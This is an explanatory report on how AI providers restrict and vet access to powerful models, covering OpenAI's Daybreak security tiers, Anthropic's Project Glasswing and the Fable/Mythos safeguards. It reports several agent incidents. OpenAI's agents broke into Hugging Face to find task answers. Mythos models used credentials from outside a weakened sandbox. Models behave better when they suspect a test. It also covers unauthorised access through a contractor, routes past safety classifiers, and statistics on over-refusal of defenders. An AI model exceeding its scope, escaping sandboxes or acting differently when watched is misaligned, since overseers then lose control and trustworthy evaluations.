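**Windsurf, June 2025.** Windsurf made a programming tool that offered models from several developers. On 3 June its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 family of models with less than five days' notice, although Windsurf wanted to pay for it. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that the company was short of computing capacity and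 wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Windsurf's free users lost access to Claude, and paying users had to rely on limited capacity that Windsurf bought from other suppliers or connect their own Anthropic accounts. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Cognition then bought Windsurf, and Claude became available in the tool again.

**OpenAI's access to Claude, August 2025.** On 1 August Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access that week. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, breaching terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems is standard in the industry, and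 called the decision disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. No notice period was mentioned in the reports, and the cut-off affected OpenAI's staff, not the public.

**Cursor, August 2026.** Cursor, another programming tool with a choice of models, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would end the contract, proposing 12 November as the shutoff date, and would not supply future models in the meantime. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of use. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and cited Musk's sworn testimony that his AI company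 xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI were by then both part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that it had to make sure clients used its upcoming model, Astra, within its terms.

The 76 days' notice was the most the contract allowed. OpenAI also published a help page with ways to keep using its models inside Cursor. Developers could enter their own API key and pay OpenAI directly, install OpenAI's programming agent Codex as an extension, or go through a cloud provider such as Amazon. A developer's own key would have worked only in the chat and agent features that run on the developer's computer, not for autocompletion, automations or agents that run in the cloud.

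The shutoff didn't happen, and users never lost the models they already had, though they spent three months not knowing whether they would. On 12 November OpenAI extended access, without a new end date according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and to add Astra. OpenAI said that technical progress by the two teams had made the agreement possible, and that the agreement put stronger protections around the use of the models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

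### Security or competition

Critics object that such terms let a provider harm a competitor and justify it as security. In the Cursor case, the market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision made model access a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, which competes with Cursor. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* quotes Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, as saying that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%. He had reason to play down the loss, but if the figure is right, OpenAI had little business to win by leaving.

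For Windsurf the objection needs little testing, because Anthropic openly gave commercial reasons. It didn't want to supply a company that its main competitor was about to own, and it didn't have enough capacity for everyone. Companies in most industries may refuse to supply a competitor, and US competition law seldom stops them. Users complained mainly about the five days' notice, which is very little time for a business to replace a supplier its product depends on.

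The term that Anthropic applied to OpenAI also protects Anthropic's commercial position, since it bans building competing products whether or not they are dangerous. OpenAI's terms similarly forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Such a ban would do the most harm if it stopped rivals from testing each other's models for safety problems. Anthropic's promise to keep access open for that purpose partly addresses this concern, but it leaves Anthropic to decide which of a competitor's queries count as testing.

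OpenAI's case against SpaceX is stronger on security grounds than the other two because it rested on past conduct, including a breach that Musk had admitted in court. But the remedy was poorly suited to the risk. If OpenAI feared that SpaceX would train its own model, Grok, on the answers from OpenAI's models, letting developers bring their own keys would not have removed that risk, because SpaceX's software would still have handled the answers. OpenAI also said it could not trust SpaceX, yet it was willing to keep supplying its existing models to the company for eleven weeks.

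The contract may explain the timing. OpenAI could cancel only for a limited period after the change of ownership, so it would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. On this reading, the August notice kept OpenAI's options open while the two companies negotiated, and the December agreement gave it the protections it wanted. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted popular models in a product that had cost it $60 billion. Clubic repeated these motives as guesses. The contractual and commercial explanations can both be true. Outsiders cannot tell how far the risk has fallen without the text of the new protections.

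The purchase had also raised fears that Anthropic would pull its models from Cursor. When OpenAI announced its decision, The Indian Express described the fears about the two companies as partly realised. Anthropic had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the new owner because it was a large customer of SpaceX's data centres, reportedly paying $1.25 billion a month, according to Clubic. Whether a provider cuts off a client may therefore depend on its business with the client's owner as well as on the owner's record.

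The objection is weaker against the ownership rule of September 2025. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on Anthropic's revenue in the hundreds of millions. An executive told the Financial Times that the aim was to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of the technology, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The rule does hinder Chinese competitors, but it also excludes many paying customers who build no models. It applies one published threshold to everyone, so a company can work out in advance whether a new investor would end its access. Cursor's users could not have predicted from any published rule what would follow from a sale to SpaceX.

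## OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted security workers

Checks on payment, identity and ownership determine who may be a customer. OpenAI's Daybreak programme selects security workers from among these customers and gives them access to models that refuse fewer of their requests. The models stay on OpenAI's servers or a cloud partner's.

Security work needs special treatment because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. A defender looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, to prove the danger is real. An attacker takes the same steps before breaking in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from someone planning to attack a system that runs it.

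A provider that judges only the text of a request will therefore refuse many defenders or help many attackers. In August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI addresses this by checking the client as well as the text, so its answer to the same request depends on who sends it. This is attribute-based access control, with "vetted security worker" as the attribute.

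*Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes two safeguards on ordinary customers' requests. The company trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and it runs classifiers that watch for suspicious activity and send risky traffic to a less capable model. OpenAI can switch off the classifiers for a single customer, but it has trained separate models to change what the model itself refuses.

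### From one pilot to two tiers

OpenAI launched the programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework, an internal scale of dangerous capabilities. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. In April OpenAI added more tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It was by then expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

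By 7 May OpenAI had three levels of access, set out in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing, in which a firm tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

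On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised trusted access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue gives vetted defenders general-purpose models with fewer refusals. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI first released in June to 20 government-approved partners (The Next Web). Red adds models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. In early September, OpenAI reported thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for water utilities, local governments and others with small security budgets (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

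GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, at first only for selected Red customers. OpenAI rates it "Critical", one level above High. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

The tiers have since come to look like this on OpenAI's help pages:

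| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Code review, malware analysis, checking repairs | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| General models with fewer refusals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The same, plus GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models |
| Specialised models | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

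A client that OpenAI has approved for one tier doesn't automatically get access to the next, and Red customers don't automatically get the newest specialised model. The programme has therefore expanded most in its lowest tier, where anyone eligible can apply. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, by contrast, admits partners by invitation.

### The same job at three levels

OpenAI's May post gives an example of how the answers change. It starts from a published vulnerability in React Server Components, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A user asks for a working demonstration of the exploit, and later asks the model to run it against a named live system.

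| Request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a demonstration exploit | Refused, and offered ways to detect the flaw instead | Wrote and documented it, with a vulnerable server to try it on | Not shown |
| Run it against a live system | Not shown | Refused, and offered a way to check systems the user owns | Built the attack and tried it successfully on a test service |

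Users with trusted access could prove that a flaw was real, but they needed GPT-5.5-Cyber to turn that proof into an attack on a running system. Penetration testers carry out such attacks as part of their job, but doing so without the owner's consent is a crime.

The published exchange does not prove that the user had permission to attack the live system. OpenAI vets the client, but it would have to vet every target too to know that each attack is lawful. Instead, it relies on the client's unverified legal attestation. This is better evidence than the purpose someone types into a form on Hugging Face, because OpenAI knows who made the attestation and can revoke their access.

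### How an individual applies

OpenAI describes the individual application, which leads only to Blue, in its help pages.

1. **Eligibility.** The applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live where OpenAI offers the programme.
2. **Account security.** The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They register at least two other ways to sign in, including a physical security key, a small device that proves by cryptography that its holder is present.
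3. **Identity.** The applicant completes an identity check.
4. **Daybreak key.** The applicant chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak.
5. **Review.** OpenAI considers the person's identity, the risk, the intended use and how far the applicant could strengthen security for others. Completing the earlier steps doesn't guarantee approval.

The physical key protects against phishing, in which a thief lures someone to a fake login page to collect their password. Logging in with the key involves no password, and the key won't work for the fake site. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager also resists phishing, but it doesn't meet the requirement because OpenAI wants a credential that nobody can copy off the device. OpenAI checks the key's model using signed information from the key.

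In August OpenAI gave individuals already in the programme until 1 September to get a key, and later moved the deadline to 1 October. An honest user who loses a key and has no other way to sign in must use a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. If the recovery key is lost too, the user may never get the account back.

### How an organisation applies

Any employee can start an organisation's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. The organisation may have to describe its security work, what it wants to do with the models and which account it will use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the verification company Persona then checks the business, and OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability. The decision specifies the tier, the models, the users and the projects. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

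Approval alone doesn't give a company access to Daybreak, because every Daybreak control is off by default. A company that uses the API divides its work into projects, each with its own keys. Only an owner of the company's whole API account, not the person who runs a project, can turn on Daybreak for that project. Nobody can turn it on for the default project, where miscellaneous work tends to end up. For staff who use ChatGPT or the programming agent Codex, an owner of the company's workspace grants Daybreak to particular roles.

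The user then has to ask for it. The Codex app has a Daybreak switch that is off by default. API requests that didn't specify a tier used to get the highest one available to the project, but starting with the model GPT-6.1 Terra, they get standard safeguards. This applies default deny and least privilege to individual requests. An employee who runs penetration tests in the morning and summarises emails from strangers in the afternoon doesn't need a model with fewer refusals for the emails, where a hidden instruction could exploit it.

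OpenAI adds conditions as the models become more dangerous. Red organisations must make employees log in through single sign-on, the organisation's own central login system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from network addresses that the organisation has registered. Someone who stole a key would also have to send requests from one of those addresses.

Clients may not resell Daybreak access, build it into products or pass on requests from customers. They may test a system they don't own if they have explicit permission, but the onboarding guide excludes security services offered to outsiders. OpenAI refers companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. Without these restrictions, an approved firm could become a reseller like those in the distillation campaigns, giving access to customers OpenAI hasn't vetted.

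The partner programme makes a controlled exception by letting partners' customers benefit from Daybreak models without their own approval. The safety of this route therefore depends on how well each partner limits what its customers can do. By September, partners were offering more than 35 products and services that used the models.

### Willingness and skill

A specialised model may refuse fewer requests than the ordinary model, be more capable, or both. If it only refuses less, an attacker who gets hold of it gains answers that the ordinary model could give but refuses to. If it is also more capable, the attacker can also do things that ordinary customers couldn't do even by tricking the ordinary model into answering.

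OpenAI said it had "primarily trained" the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. That description fits the full version less well. When OpenAI released it on 22 June, with *Daybreak* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman claimed the best performance yet on CyberGym, a security benchmark, in a post reproduced by TestingCatalog.

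For the August release, OpenAI collected requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

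Blue made almost no difference here because it removes the classifiers but leaves the model's own refusals in place. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's saved cookies. Sol, with or without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. OpenAI chose requests at the extreme end of security work, so these figures don't show how useful Blue is for the more routine tasks it is meant for. The post gives no comparable rates for those tasks.

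GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits and at judging the severity of new ones. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test under the standard step limit. For a customer moving from Blue to Red in August, the model's compliance therefore increased far more than its ability.

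In November OpenAI claimed a clearer gain in ability, saying that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra, the general model it is built on, on most security tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given vulnerability, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, Astra 42.4% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%. Astra already accounted for about 10 of the 16 points gained since GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the specialised training added at most six points of ability, and fewer if some of Astra's failures on the test were refusals.

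ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Blue refused all of them. The 95.0% figure from August measures how often the model responded to a request, whereas RemoteExploitBench apparently required a working exploit, so the two figures aren't comparable. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies that the test had about 20 tasks, too few for a precise estimate.

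Nearly all these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The strongest outside evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The model also produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. An attacker with this model would have many ways to break into systems, so the quality of vetting matters more than it did in May.

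### How many attackers get through

Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. Suppose also that the check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. OpenAI has not published the real rates.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 9,900 |
| Admitted | 5 | 9,405 |
| Refused | 95 | 495 |

Vetting cuts the share of attackers from 1 in 100 applicants to about 1 in 1,900 admitted clients, but five attackers still get a model that refuses fewer requests. Of the 590 applicants turned away, 495 (84%) are honest, because far more honest people than attackers applied.

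If everyone who fails may try once more, and the check has the same error rates each time, the number of honest people refused falls from 495 to about 25, while the number of attackers admitted rises from 5 to about 10. In practice both changes would be smaller, because a forged passport that failed once will probably fail again, and so will a genuine one that the software can't read.

Vetting also can't stop someone from stealing an account after OpenAI has approved it. If each of the 9,405 honest clients has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of their account, thieves will take over about nine accounts a year, nearly twice the number of attackers who got through the check. This is the best argument for physical keys. A stricter identity check wouldn't prevent these thefts, because the account holders are honest.

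OpenAI therefore has to keep monitoring clients after it admits them. A client's employee may later turn against it, or the client may take on work outside the purpose it declared, and OpenAI couldn't have seen either when the client applied. Monitoring is also more effective for vetted clients than for anonymous ones, because OpenAI can ask a named organisation to explain a suspicious session, and a banned client can't just open another account with a new email address.

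Monitoring can conflict with confidentiality, since security firms handle details of flaws their clients haven't fixed yet. Some API customers have Zero Data Retention, which limits the data OpenAI keeps from their traffic. Daybreak approval doesn't include this, and projects that have it generally also need a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

An honest client can also do harm if its AI agent goes beyond its assigned task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to a task they had been set. OpenAI then built a test modelled on the incident, in which an agent comes across a service outside its permitted scope. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber left the service alone in 94.49% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93%, so violations fell from about 1 run in 18 to 1 in 1,400. The real violation rate may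 be higher, because a model might recognise the test and behave better than usual. According to The Insider, this possibility still worries OpenAI.

The safest place to stop such an agent is on the client's side, before its commands reach another system. OpenAI advises clients to run agents in isolated environments and to specify which systems the agents may access. Codex also has a mode that reviews risky actions before they run. In August OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to use this mode but didn't require it, so this part of the enforcement depends on how careful each client is.

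### How clients lose access

An individual loses Daybreak approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying physical key on their account. To regain it, they have to fix the problem, verify their identity again and go through another review. Their ordinary ChatGPT account and past conversations are unaffected.

In August 2026 OpenAI removed Blue access from some researchers' individual accounts after correcting a technical problem in its verification process that had affected them. It apologised on its help page and said the error was its own. It emailed the researchers to ask them to verify again and reapply under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. The notice did not include the number of accounts or the nature of the fault. The faulty process had probably admitted people without a complete check, since OpenAI removed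 their access after correcting it.

If so, OpenAI had good reason to check these people again, but it could have let them keep their access while it did so. That would have given any attackers among them a few more days of access, whereas cutting everyone off at once interrupted honest users' work. Saltzer and Schroeder described this dilemma of revocation.

The appeals policy made the error worse for those affected. According to OpenAI's help page at the time, applicants could not retry or appeal, and support staff could neither overrule nor explain a result. The email let these researchers apply again, but anyone the check then wrongly rejected had no way to challenge the result. Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder for attackers to learn how to pass, but it also prevents honest people from correcting a mistake. OpenAI later relaxed the rule so that applicants can try again if the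 verification system offers another attempt, but support staff still can't change a decision.

### The complaint about Blue

According to a TechCrunch report summarised by The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models without approval and with the guardrails removed.

The complaint is strongest for independent researchers. They can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions, and Blue leaves them with the standard safeguards on Astra and the newer models. Astra with Blue refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, so an open model that completed one task would have done better. The complaint is weaker for routine defence, because Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A fair test would compare those two models under Blue with the best unrestricted open model on independent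 researchers' everyday work.

OpenAI has responded to frustration over refusals by widening access in stages. It presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as an answer for researchers who kept getting refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. In May it said it expected access to broaden as identity checks and monitoring improved, and it later said it was working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. So far it has done this only for Blue users in organisations that also have Red approval, which doesn't help people who work alone.

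Some of the organisations with access are public bodies that have reported results. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik's network routers, according to OpenAI, and MikroTik released fixes. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found four in software used by EU institutions. A wider review used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects, whose maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. These cases show that vetted outsiders can use the models to repair real systems, but they can't show how many more flaws independent researchers would have found with the same access.

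## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and access by invitation

OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted security workers takes applications, whereas Anthropic began by choosing its clients itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public, and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work.

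Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations, which the statement doesn't name, also got access. Anthropic said it chose them because they build or maintain critical software.

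Anthropic withheld the model because of the thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities it reported finding in a few weeks of testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*, Anthropic said the skill came from general progress in reasoning and programming, not from training the model specifically to exploit software. A developer may therefore have to restrict a model it never designed for security work.

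Partners could use Mythos Preview on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure individual devices and carry out penetration tests. They reached the model through Anthropic's API or cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they did not receive the weights. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

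The original agreements also bound partners to confidentiality, which was a problem when a partner found a flaw in software that other companies also used. In May, Anthropic relaxed the terms so that partners could publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer reason for choosing partners than the April statement did: a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement doesn't list them.

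### Unauthorised users in a contractor's environment

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly by using the access one of them had as a worker for an Anthropic contractor. They said they wanted to try out new models, not cause harm, and had not used Mythos Preview for security work. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

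The main evidence that the use was harmless is the users' own account. If that account is true, it helps explain how they could continue for two weeks, because monitoring that looks for attacks is unlikely to flag a few people sending ordinary requests.

Anthropic had picked about 50 organisations with some care, but the intruders got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. A provider approves organisations, but the people and programs that log in may not belong to them. If each of 200 partners lets 50 employees and contractors use the model, 10,000 people hold credentials, and any of them could share a login or have it stolen. The provider has to defend a boundary that includes its partners' staff, suppliers and cloud accounts, although it manages almost none of them.

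Separate credentials for each person let the provider cut off one user without cutting off the whole partner. Requiring a physical key or a registered network for login also helps. Neither measure stops an authorised worker from deliberately sharing a session, so the provider also needs logs of who sent what. Anthropic's May progress report and June announcement don't mention the incident.

### What partners found, and who counted it

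By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders could not check the total, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model had a better false-alarm rate than human testers.

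The evidence is better for open-source software, where Anthropic itself ran the model on more than 1,000 projects. Six independent security firms checked most of the sample, and Anthropic checked a few cases.

| Open-source flaws, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be genuine | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
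| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws since repaired | 75 |

The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but reviewers lowered the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. Getting the flaws fixed was harder. A serious bug took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

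In June The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* objected that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's claims and that only 14% of its 10,000 critical discoveries had been patched. The 14% appears to come from 75 repairs out of 530 reports, which cover only open-source projects. The May update gives no total for repairs by partners, who could probably work faster because they were fixing their own code. The objection about verification is fair for the partners' total but too strong for the open-source results. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

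By October the count had grown to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners found between April and July. Anthropic's own open-source scans added 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its figures came from a survey of a limited number of partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The survey produced 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings differently (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026)).

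Multiplying by five assumes that the partners that didn't answer the survey had found about as many flaws as those that did. Partners that found many flaws have more reason to answer, so the estimate may well be too high. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that repairs were still far behind, with just over 9,300 patches released. The number of flaws repaired may be larger, because one patch can fix several.

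### One model in two forms

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. A week later it released such a model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguard classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas.

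When a classifier flags a Fable user's request as dangerous, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it, so the user gets a weaker reply instead of a refusal. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This partly reconciles the two June statements. Anthropic could not yet precisely separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so it released the model with filters that also caught many harmless ones.

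For its top tier, OpenAI trains separate models that refuse less. Anthropic's design avoids the extra training, so approved clients can have the newest model on the day the public gets it. Anthropic can approve or remove a client just by changing which classifiers apply to the account. The drawback is that a user who gets a request past Fable's classifiers reaches the same model that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners, so the safety of the public version depends heavily on how well those classifiers work.

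Anthropic can also lift safeguards for one subject and keep them for another. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, Mythos 5 and its September successor, Mythos 5.1, kept the restrictions on dual-use biology research (work that could help make a cure or a weapon). A bank with access for security work therefore didn't also get help with biological viruses, in line with the principle of least privilege.

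The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 interrupted access to both. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further route to Mythos 5, the restricted model. Customers could use it inside Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and proposes repairs. They get the results of one kind of task instead of a model that will answer any security question. Like the forwarding program in a capability system, the product stands between the customer and the model, and Anthropic can change or close it.

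Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September, again as one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Mythos 5.1 was available only through trusted-access programmes. The 5.2 versions came out on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocked requests is an improvement only if that is true, and these figures can't confirm it because they don't count the dangerous requests that got through.

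The same report gives a reason to limit what an approved partner's agent can reach. Anthropic ran its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs. Most tasks could not be solved inside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, so the improvement could be smaller in real use.

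### Access for biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. As in security work, the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

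The classifier works from written rules on what to block and what to allow. Anthropic blocks clearly harmful and dual-use requests and, as a safety margin, requests that are very probably harmless but close to the line. The wide margin at launch blocked questions about a laboratory result or a school topic. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. It reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

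This helped patients and students more than researchers. Fable still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A better classifier can't fix this, so Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals Claude models with fewer biology safeguards. The program was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs. By November, organisations could apply, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states.

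The case for caution is stronger in biology than in security. A software company can release a fix within weeks of learning about a flaw, while a new vaccine usually takes far longer. But delay also does serious harm in biology, because it slows research into treatments.

### From invitation to application

For its first six months, Glasswing ran alongside the Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing gave chosen organisations access to Mythos, while the Cyber Verification Program let security professionals apply to use Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October, Anthropic merged them into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and future models.

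| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | The same, plus penetration tests and simulated attacks on systems the client may test | Tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who is eligible | Organisations, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Organisations only | A small group of verified organisations |
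| Checks | Identity and a paid plan | The business, phishing-resistant login and managed credentials | Review of each applicant together with the US government |

Anthropic aims to answer applications for the first tier within a few days. Red Team reviews may take a few weeks, and qualifying organisations get Defense Access while they wait, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new review for the models they already used. The programme normally requires Anthropic to keep data on a client's use to check for misuse. Anthropic has promised a system that would let eligible companies store this data in cloud accounts they control.

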